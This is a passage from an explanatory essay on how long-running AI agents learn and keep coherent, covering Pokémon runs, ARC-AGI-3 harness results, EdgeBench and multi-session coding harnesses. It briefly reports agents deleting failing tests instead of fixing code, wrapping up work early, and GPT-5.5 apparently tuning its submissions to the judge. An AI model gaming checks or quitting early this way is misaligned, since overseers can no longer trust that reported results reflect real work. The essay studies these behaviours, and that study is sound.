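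Claude progressed slowly. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* explains that each "action" was a full analysis of the situation, often several paragraphs long, followed by an input to the game. Anthropic's progress chart ran to 35,000 of these actions, which covered only a small part of the game. On its second attempt, Claude reached Vermilion City with two badges. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* credits Claude with three badges and reports that Claude spent nearly 80 hours in Mt. Moon, an early cave, before finding the ladder out.

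Some of Claude's trouble was visual. It often mistook its own character for somebody else on the screen, which is weak evidence about its coherence. But it also held on to wrong guesses. David Hershey, who leads the project, said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that 3.7 Sonnet spent less time stuck on assumptions than earlier models, but could still make a guess and act on it for hours. The Vending-Bench agents that mistook an expected delivery for a completed one had much the same problem.

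Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a more elaborate harness for Pokémon Blue. It gave the model data from the game's memory as well as a screenshot, and replaced the recorded actions with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini with a different prompt read the same context and criticised the play. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces a fuller version of this description, in which the agent also tracked a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal. The agent could call two other copies of Gemini, one to find paths and one to solve the boulder puzzles in Victory Road.

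Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game in 406 hours. Its harness presumably helped a lot, since it included a helper for finding paths, and Claude had lost so much time in a maze. But the model mattered too, because different Gemini models made very different progress in the same harness. Claude and Gemini played in different harnesses, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them came from the models.

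Gemini reportedly tended to repeat past actions instead of forming new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that agents loop more often later in a run. But a long context in Pokémon can also mean that the agent is stuck at a hard place, which could itself cause the repetition. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to restart the agent from the same spot, once with a short history and once with a long one.

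### Later runs and what they show

OpenAI's GPT-5 finished its game in 6,470 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 was still stuck in an office building called Silph Co. after 48,000 steps. It later got out and won all eight badges, and Claude has since won the final battles too. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness that supplied only images, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

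Step counts are a poor way to compare models across harnesses, because a step can be one button press or a walk across a whole map, depending on the tools. GPT-5 finished the game in less than a fifth of the steps Claude 3.7 Sonnet took to get through a small part of it, but their steps weren't equivalent. Hours aren't much better, because they also depend on how fast each model acts. Gemini 2.5 Flash took more actions than the larger model to reach its goals, but each action was much faster.

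These runs are good evidence that agents with frozen weights can keep pursuing a goal over thousands of actions with the help of notes and summaries. They are weaker evidence of learning, because a model may already have memorised useful facts from walkthroughs, such as the order of the gyms and which creatures beat which. Walkthroughs help less in mazes, where the player has to match the text to the screen and track its own position. Mazes were among the places where Claude got stuck.

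Using a newer game only partly solves this problem. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and the model's training data probably included a lot about the original.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built ARC-AGI-3 so that memorised knowledge would help as little as possible. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games (called environments). Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose.

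Each turn, the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player that doesn't learn as it plays shouldn't get far.

A player can also win by trying everything. The two best entries in a preview contest in 2025 explored as many actions as they could in the hope of hitting a winning combination. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores players by how few actions they need. If a is the player's number of actions on a level and h is the human baseline, the score for completing the level is

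S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 1% on that level. In a game of five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. It scores 100%, 25% and about 6% on those levels, and about 11% for the game.

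The claim that people "can solve 100%" of the games means that, for each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed all the levels without having seen the game before. Many of the others failed. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### What a player has to work out

In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation compared the models' reasoning on the public games with a correct strategy for each. In the game cd82, a player has to discover four things:

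1. One key turns a container.
2. Another key dips it or pours paint.
3. The way the container is facing controls which side gets the paint.
4. The pattern in the top left is the picture to copy.

The player then has to combine these by turning the container to match the target before dipping it. Claude Opus 4.7 knew about the turning by step 4 and had seen the paint by step 6, but it never combined them into a plan and scored 0%. This was the most common kind of failure ARC Prize found, in which models could tell what an action had just done but not what it was for.

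Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. In ka59, a game with two characters and two targets, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with the false theory that clicking teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but by then the model had turned its mistake into a rule of clicking each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

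Here, learning from context made the model play worse. This differs from the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, because the model drew the wrong lesson from a success in its context. A person could easily make the same mistake, but would probably give up the rule after it failed often enough.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about combining keys, was Breakout. In ar25, where movements are mirrored, it identified the mirror effect but kept interpreting the game as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Knowledge from training that would help in Pokémon therefore led to wasted actions in these games.

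### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The table shows how quickly scores rose on the semi-private games. The later rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state the harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
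| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

The March figure is from the April edition of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. If every game had five levels, an agent would get about that score by completing the first level of four of the 55 games as efficiently as the human baseline and completing no other levels.

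Opus 5 must have completed many levels that Opus 4.6 couldn't, because greater efficiency alone can't explain the rise to 30%. The harness stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people typically need, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. Using fewer actions on the same levels could therefore raise the total about thirtyfold at most, but it rose sixtyfold. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

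ARC Prize also reworded the prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, inviting the model to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Because of the cost, it did not retest the six earlier models. Some of the rise since March may therefore come from the new wording, although Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5% with it.

Skill at puzzles that don't require exploring doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-3 scores either. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark that provides all the examples upfront, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and Opus 5 scored 90.4%, yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3. The interface may account for some of that difference. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available in Claude's.

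### What the two harnesses keep

In July, OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. If the harness writes one character per cell, that limit leaves room for about 42 grids, while a run can last for hundreds of actions.

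OpenAI then ran the public games with both settings changed. Its harness kept the reasoning and compacted the context when it filled up, instead of cutting off the oldest part. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and it didn't publish a separate score for each change. But ARC Prize found a larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games.

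According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness keeps notes that the model has chosen to write, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
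|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 percentage points. Astra scored almost the same at every setting when its reasoning was preserved, but in the Standard harness its score depended heavily on how much it thought, presumably because it had to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes at each action.

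Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, but reading the replies would show whether this one is right.

The model has the same weights in both columns, so the extra points come from how the harness manages context. As in Pai and Xian's MD5 test, the model depended heavily on its earlier reasoning. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game may take dozens of actions, so a model can't redo that work every turn as easily as it can recompute a running sum.

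Compaction looks better here than it did in Vending-Bench because the alternative in OpenAI's tests was to lose the oldest record altogether, and even a poor summary of the first level is probably better than no record of it.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to Astra's top score because it relied on a proprietary harness. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, and treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter score seems at least as relevant to whether models can stay coherent, because people who use these models for long tasks normally have both features on.

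The objection to harnesses is stronger when they are built for particular games, because a strategy that suits some games can be useless in others. The foundation gave the designers of a Duke University harness a few public games to work on. Their harness, which let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python code to search its own history, raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the context are general features, and they helped Astra across nearly the whole semi-private set.

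### Learning during play or better training

Astra's notes contain facts about individual games that it could hardly have known beforehand, unless those games, which were public, were in its training data. It looks very much as if Astra learned the rules from play. In one game, it recorded which coordinates rotated a mechanism and which lengthened it, in a shorthand it had made up. In a separate test, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened.

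Astra scored much higher when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, which supports the idea that it was learning in context. But that reasoning also contains plans and half-finished calculations, so some of the gain may come from being able to continue them.

Agno, a vendor of agent software, tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on the public games with and without notes written by a larger model. It scored 37.33 without the notes and 96.42 with them, using a third as many tokens. Nearly all of the gain came from information in the context. But if the notes recorded how to solve the same games, Flash may only have been following directions. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a perfect score there doesn't require any learning.

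Apart from changes to the harness and the prompt, the improvement from one model to the next has to come from training. Training may have made the models better at learning new games, or it may have taught them so many similar games that they had little left to learn. ARC Prize believes the second has happened with its earlier benchmarks. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that the numbers stood for, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or explained what the numbers meant.

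The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made the private games different from the public ones to make this kind of preparation harder. Developers could still generate millions of puzzle games and train a model on them. That model might recognise most of a new game's rules after a few actions, and we couldn't tell from its score whether it had a more general ability to learn.

At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, averaging 51.7% fewer per level. This doesn't prove that Astra learns faster than people, because the human testers earned a bonus for each game they completed and so had little reason to save actions, while Astra could think at length before every move.

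ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions that a player who already knows the rules would need. People on their first attempt need more because they use some actions to explore. A model that came close to the minimum on games it had never seen would hardly be exploring, which would suggest that it already knew the rules or was very good at guessing them.

Researchers could get better evidence by changing the games or the history given to the model. If they swapped the functions of two keys in a familiar game without changing its appearance, a model relying on memory should do badly at first, while one that learns should adjust after a few actions. They could also start a model on the fourth level of a new game, once with its record of the first three levels and once without. If the model needed many fewer actions with the record, even on levels whose solutions the record did not contain,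 it would have learned something about the game that carried over.

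## Whether learning from context can replace learning in the weights

A game in ARC-AGI-3 lasts hundreds of actions, and GPT-6 Astra seems to have learned the rules from its own record of play. But a person who joins a software project keeps learning for months. In March 2025, Gwern Branwen argued that a model can't keep learning for that long from context alone, and that its weights would have to change while it works.

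### Gwern's argument

The argument starts from the steep fall in METR's success curves.

1. A long task contains many critical steps, and the agent has to get all of them right. If its error rate per step is fixed, its chance of success falls from near certainty to near zero as the steps add up.
2. People don't run into this wall. Someone who can't finish a task in 4 hours may well finish it in 48 or 96, and a person who fails at a step can repeat it until they almost always get it right.
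3. That practice may lie millions of tokens in the past, counting everything the person saw and heard, with other tasks in between. Gwern doubted that attention over a context window could explain such learning.
4. GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have frozen weights, so they can't learn this way while they work. They can only search for a solution with the skills they already have.
5. If a model updated its weights during a task, its success should fall more gradually with length and level off at a higher rate.

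Gwern's main analogy is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Training took it from a feeble Go player to one far better than any human, with a network of the same size. In his view, developers likewise got from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet by training better networks, not by giving GPT-2 longer prompts or more attempts.

He also argued that if attention were a full substitute for training, developers could skip training and feed trillions of tokens to a model through its context. Nobody would fine-tune a model either, because they could put the dataset in the prompt and cache it.

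METR's author had claimed that current models learn a lot in context, with no clear limit, and the challenge defeats only a stronger claim than that. An agent on a software project already knows English and Python. It needs to learn where things are, which tests are unreliable and what it has already tried. Developers would also have a reason to fine-tune even if models learned equally well in context. Caching saves the model from reprocessing the dataset, but each new token still has to attend to it, whereas the computation for fine-tuning is done once.

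The comparison with people also mixes two curves. METR plots success against the length of different tasks, and people's success falls on that chart too. Gwern's second step is about what happens when a worker spends more time on a single task. Testing that requires keeping the task fixed and varying the time.

### How attention could do the work of training

Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention. Attention relates each token to earlier ones. A transformer has many attention heads, and each searches the earlier text for something different.

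Some attention heads are induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose a log contains "port 8471" and, a thousand tokens later, the model has just written "port". An induction head makes "8471" more likely to come next because it followed the earlier "port". This takes two heads in different layers. One labels each token with the token before it, and the other attends to tokens whose label matches the current token.

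In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for much of in-context learning. In small models, the heads formed at the stage of training when in-context learning suddenly improved. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

Another proposal is that attention acts like gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Take a tiny model that predicts y as w·x, and let w start at zero. After one training step on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), with squared error and a learning rate η, the weight is

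w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A simplified attention head computes the same sum. It takes the dot product xᵢ·x of each earlier input with the new one, multiplies it by the earlier answer, and adds up the results. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the prediction for 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The head has applied the rule "double it" although none of the transformer's own weights changed.

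Von Oswald and colleagues published a construction of this kind in 2022 and found that small transformers trained on such problems learned something close to it. The construction shows that attention can work this way, but researchers still dispute whether it does in large language models. Large models use a more complicated form of attention and learn from text instead of pairs of numbers.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues made a more general connection in 2025. Let a be the output of an attention layer for some token without the context, a′ the output with it, and W the weights of the next layer. Then

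Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

The context therefore has the same effect on that layer as a temporary change ΔW in its weights. But such a ΔW exists for any context, including a misleading one, so the equation doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful. The change is also different for every token, and it disappears when the text leaves the window, whereas the people in Gwern's argument keep what they have learned.

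### Training a model to learn from its record

Training can produce a model that later improves by trial and error without changing its weights. Researchers had shown this by 2016 with recurrent networks, an older type of neural network. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind showed it with a transformer, using a method they called algorithm distillation. They recorded the full training histories of reinforcement-learning agents, from clumsy first attempts to skilled play, and trained the transformer to predict each next action. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next, because the most likely continuation of such a record is further improvement. Self-conditioning looks like the same tendency applied to a record containing mistakes, where the most likely continuation is another mistake.

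In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested many-shot learning, in which the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of worked examples, far more than GPT-3 had room for. Performance rose on a wide range of tasks, and with enough examples a model could override associations from its training. But somebody had prepared those examples, and an agent has to produce its own.

How well a model learns from its context also depends on how its weights were trained. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned four open models on prompts that contained worked examples, for translation, database queries and parsing sentences in several languages. Models trained with random examples gained little from relevant ones in the prompt. Models trained with very similar examples became more prone to copy answers, and did worse when no close match was available. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples in training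 fixed both problems.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier systems improve over a sequence of related tasks. Its measure of gain is meant to exclude what the model could already do. The agents often overfitted to what they had just observed or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier. Dedicated memory systems didn't solve this, and leaving the earlier experience in the context worked better than any of them.

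In *UltraHorizon*, agents have to discover hidden rules by experiment, and the longest runs average more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens. People scored much higher than the models, and simply scaling up didn't close the gap. Models have since reached nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires finding hidden rules, so the gap is probably smaller now.

### What extra hours buy

METR (2026) compares agents to the hare and people to the tortoise. Agents typically do better on a small budget and people on a large one, because the agents' scores flatten sooner. METR bases this partly on RE-Bench, the 2024 collection of machine learning research problems that supplied the eight-hour tasks in its original suite. The agents of 2024 are obsolete, but in July 2026 METR still considered the pattern accurate for most tasks.

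Some apparent limits on what models can do come from the token limit set by the test. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity exercises. Tasks that take people longer generally needed more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Such a limit probably doesn't explain the curves Gwern was discussing, because Kwa and colleagues allowed enough tokens for the models' success to level off.

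### EdgeBench's twelve-hour runs

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, is the largest test of what agents do with more time. The researchers gave five models 134 tasks, with at least 12 hours for each. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another language, proving theorems in Lean, and running a transport company in a simulation game. Experts needed an estimated average of 57 hours per task.

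The agents get feedback by running tests and simulations in their own workspace, as often as they like, and by submitting their work to a separate judge. The judge checks the work against hidden cases and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. Agents usually have to wait between submissions. The harness restarts any agent that crashes or tries to stop early, so the runs show what agents achieve when they are prevented from giving up.

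Each model attempted each task three times. The scores run from 0 to 100 and count the best result so far.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

All five models kept improving, but more and more slowly. Opus 4.8 reached three quarters of its final score in two hours and gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours. The table records the best result so far, so a score can't fall. An agent that stopped working sensibly after six hours would therefore show the same flat score as one that kept working sensibly but found nothing better.

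Zhu and colleagues fitted the averages with the curve

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. A ceiling of 54.5, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β slightly above 1 reproduce all six of Opus 4.8's published averages to within 0.3 points. On that curve, another 12 hours would add about 1.6 points. The formula also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. According to the paper, the ceiling may not be permanent, since longer runs may lead to approaches that shorter ones never reach.

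The good fit is weak evidence that the agents were learning, because an agent that made independent attempts and kept the best would also produce a rising curve that flattens. The formula's typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.404 for a Weibull curve, which is closer to what repeated attempts would give. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps that disappear in the average.

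### Continuous runs against restarts

To separate learning from luck, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on each of 17 tasks both continuously for 12 hours and in six separate two-hour attempts. Each attempt started from scratch, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience added 6.9 points.

But the restarts deleted the agent's files as well as its history. A programmer who lost all their code every two hours would also do worse, even if they remembered everything they had learned. The result shows that the runs built on earlier work, but not how much of the benefit came through the context.

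Another of the paper's experiments comes closer to separating the two. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 worked on 14 tasks, either in one continuing session or in a series of fresh sessions of up to two hours. Between fresh sessions, the agent kept its files and a progress note, to which the harness added the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6 in the continuing session and 43.4 in the fresh ones, and GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1 and 27.6. Clearing the context between sessions didn't lower either model's average score when the files and the note were kept.

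The averages hide large differences between tasks. With fresh sessions, GPT-5.5 gained 24 points on tracing the source of groundwater pollution, but lost 20 on a compiler and 21 on a backend design. The losses may have come on tasks with many connected parts, where a short note leaves out too much. With about three runs per task, some of these differences are surely noise. The continuing session wasn't a complete record either, because the harness compacted it at 256,000 tokens.

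The cleanest test of the context itself changed only the size of the window. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a window of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12 hours. So the extra text was useful even to an agent with files and notes. But the gap shrank slightly over time, and it should have grown if a longer record let the agent keep learning for longer. The benefit seems to come early, perhaps because an agent with the larger window rarely has to work from a summary.

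The larger context window could explain Opus 4.8's lead in the table of scores. Opus 4.8 was the only model with a window of 1 million tokens, and it beat GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points, less than the larger window added on the 42 tasks.

### What one agent learned about gravitational waves

In one EdgeBench task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of the submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points.

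The agent did respond to what it found. After changes to its signal processing stopped helping, the judge's scores for the separate parts showed that the motion of the two black holes was the largest remaining problem. The agent worked on that part alone and raised its score from 64 to 89 within about an hour. Later it left that part unchanged and raised the score for the Hanford detector's waveform from 47 to 95.

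Some of this was probably learning about the judge. The same wave reached the detector at Livingston, yet the final score for that waveform was only 57, and both time-frequency charts scored below 45. An agent that had worked out how to process such signals should have improved its results for both detectors. The paper attributes much of the score to calibration and parameter search, which it says don't replace a coherent analysis.

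### Better learners or better models

Newer models also improve faster. Zhu and colleagues selected 18 tasks on which models' first attempts scored similarly, and measured the gain over the next two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the overall trend was a doubling roughly every three months. A larger share of the later models' submissions were improvements, so the growth came not only from submitting more often.

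Models with equal first scores may still differ in what they know, so part of the gain may come from skills that a first attempt doesn't reveal. Either way, the gain comes from training. In the main results, Opus 4.8 scored about as much in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in 12. Gwern's observation that progress comes from training better networks still holds, and training has improved, among other things, how well a network uses its own experience.

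*EdgeBench* has no human learning curves, so it can't test whether people would have kept improving. It discusses another experiment that did compare models with people, using a 2022 programming contest that originally lasted two weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the contest five times, for 24 hours per attempt. They improved quickly in the first few hours and had levelled off by the end of the day. The best human contestants started more slowly, kept improving for days and finished far ahead.

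The researchers compared improvement over time with what repeated guessing would achieve. If one contestant makes twice as many independent attempts as another of the same ability, the first contestant's best attempt beats the other's two times out of three. Towards the end of the day, the agents were improving more slowly than this, while people improved faster than this over the two weeks. That fits Gwern's view that people learn while models search.

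This comparison covers only one puzzle, though, and the human group included only top finishers, which favours people who kept improving. Zhu and colleagues add that the human curve may also flatten over a longer period. The agents' runs ended after a day, so nobody knows what they would have done in the second week.

### How much experience fits into a window

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much work a context window can hold. If a computer records two screenshots a second and each takes 250 tokens, an hour of work uses 1.8 million tokens. At that rate, a context window of a million tokens holds about half an hour of work, and one of 10 million holds a little under six hours.

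Text takes up far less room. In Epoch AI's example, a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000 tokens. The total rounds up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 36 million a year.

| Window | Recorded as screenshots | Recorded as text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
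| 10 billion tokens | 8 months without a break | over 270 years |

For the same six hours of work, the screenshots need more than a hundred times as many tokens as the text. The text leaves out a lot, such as page layout and cursor movement, and it depends on somebody being able to write down a person's thoughts. A coding agent loses less because most of what it works with is already text.

An agent also fills its context window faster than a person would. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes a million tokens in five and a half hours, before counting anything it reads. But the longest runs in *UltraHorizon* used about 500 tokens per tool call, and at that rate a million tokens hold 2,000 calls. Current windows can therefore hold hundreds of steps if the results are short, but not weeks of continuous work.

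When Epoch AI made its estimate, context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that pace, a window of 1 million tokens would have reached 30 million within a year, but the largest window in *EdgeBench*, in July 2026, was still 1 million. Cost is one obstacle. Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens because it was too expensive to run.

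A model can also fail to use a text well even when it fits into the window. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents more and more steps on tasks from several domains, and concluded that the accumulated history eventually overwhelms their reasoning and makes them unstable. Epoch AI notes that models can become incoherent long before the window is full. Yet Opus 4.8 did better with a window five times as large. The loss of accuracy in long contexts seems to vary by model and task, and in the running-sum test it was smaller in larger models.

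### Longer windows, notes and weight updates

The 2026 paper *When Thoughts Become Memory* treats Gwern's question about fine-tuning mathematically, comparing a model that reads examples in its context with one that is fine-tuned on them. Roughly, neither model can gain more than its available examples reveal about the task, apart from a correction for the model's starting assumptions. The first model can use only the examples that fit in its context window, and the second can use only what its changed weights can store.

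If all the examples fit into the window, a model that used them perfectly would do at least as well as a fine-tuned one, so any advantage of fine-tuning measures how much of its context the model fails to use. If the examples overflow the window, fine-tuning can do better than even a model that uses its context perfectly. But if fine-tuning changes too few parameters to store what the context holds, it may never match learning from context, however much data it gets. The proof assumes independent examples of a single task, whereas each action in an agent's history depends on earlier ones. It still explains why people fine-tune models that are good at learning in context.

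Written notes let an agent work beyond its context window with little loss. They worked about as well as a continuing session in *EdgeBench*, and a larger model's notes helped Gemini 3.7 Flash a great deal in ARC-AGI-3. Notes are less reliable when the agent has to decide what will matter later. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems did worse than the plain record, and Opus 4.8 filled its Vending-Bench runs with overlapping notes. One Claude Code user complained that it would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Notes also work poorly for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the saxophone.

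Software can also update a model's weights while the model works. Dynamic evaluation, the method Gwern mentioned, does this with a small training step on each stretch of text the model has just processed. What the model learns this way takes up no room in the context window. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a model on the examples in each ARC puzzle before it answered, and its accuracy rose severalfold. This shows that weight updates during use can improve accuracy beyond what the same examples in a prompt achieve. The result may not carry over to agents, because an agent's history is full of false starts, while each puzzle has a few clean examples with correct answers.

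Training on such a history could make the mistakes permanent. The *DeLoop* experiments avoided this by training models away from their own loops, but that training took place between runs.

A more basic objection to Gwern's remedy comes from a later discussion, in which one participant argued that models lack people's ability to generalise from a few cases, and that this ability has little to do with whether learning is continual. Ordinary training needs many examples, so an agent that meets a strange bug once may learn more from having the description in its context than from one small change to its weights.

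### Which limits remain

In-context learning removes the limit that Gwern's fourth step describes, at least over hours. A model with frozen weights can discover new information, act on it and get better at its current task. Astra's play and the improvement in EdgeBench are hard to explain otherwise, even if some of the EdgeBench improvement was luck or tuning to the judge.

Learning from context helps models avoid repeating old mistakes. Qwen3-8B rarely repeated its last call when its context included a record of it. But models still loop even with the full record in context, and a false belief in the context can mislead them for the rest of a run. The size of the context window has become less of a constraint because text takes fewer tokens than screenshots. Files, notes and summaries let models keep information beyond the window, but they lose details that nobody thought to keep.

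That leaves the flattening after the first few hours, which could come from frozen weights, as Gwern's fifth step implies, or from tasks whose remaining points are hard to get. To tell which, researchers would have to compare a model that updates its weights during runs of several days with the same model using only its context and notes.

With frozen weights, the agent also gains nothing lasting from its work. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to long-term memory loss. When a session ends, the agent loses whatever it didn't write down, and it starts the next one as a newcomer to the project, like METR's outside contractors.

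## Software and research projects that last for days

Agents can work on a project too long for one context window if each session leaves enough for the next to continue. In 2026, teams of agents working this way wrote a web browser, a C compiler and a new version of a widely used programming tool, each within about two weeks. Most of the published figures come from the developers. In a separate test, agents spent six days on open-ended research questions, and the researchers who supplied the questions rejected the resulting papers.

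### How one session hands over to the next

When a context window fills up, the harness can compact the history or reset the context. In a reset, it ends the session and starts a new one with an empty context and a written handover. Anthropic found that compaction alone wasn't enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. A reset prevents this behavior, which the company calls "context anxiety".

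In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* presented a harness for such handovers. *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes its files and steps:

1. An initializer agent runs once. It expands the user's request into a list of features, feature-list.json, and writes init.sh, a script that every later session runs when it starts.
2. A coding agent works on one feature and runs the tests.
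3. It leaves a note in claude-progress.txt and commits the code to git, a program that stores successive versions of a project's files.
4. The harness starts a new coding agent with an empty context, which runs the script and continues with the next piece of work.

Suppose the first coding agent built a login page after finding that one library didn't work. The second agent can see the page in the code and run the tests to check whether it still works. But it can learn about the failed library only from the note, and if the first agent left that out, the second may well try the same library again.

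The feature list makes it harder for an agent to declare the project finished too early, because the criteria were written to a file before the work began. The prompt also forbids agents from removing or editing tests, since they sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the code.

How much of this structure a project needs depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short sprints. In one run, an agent building a music production app worked for over two hours and, in the engineer's judgement, stayed coherent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that a harness contains assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that these assumptions go out of date.

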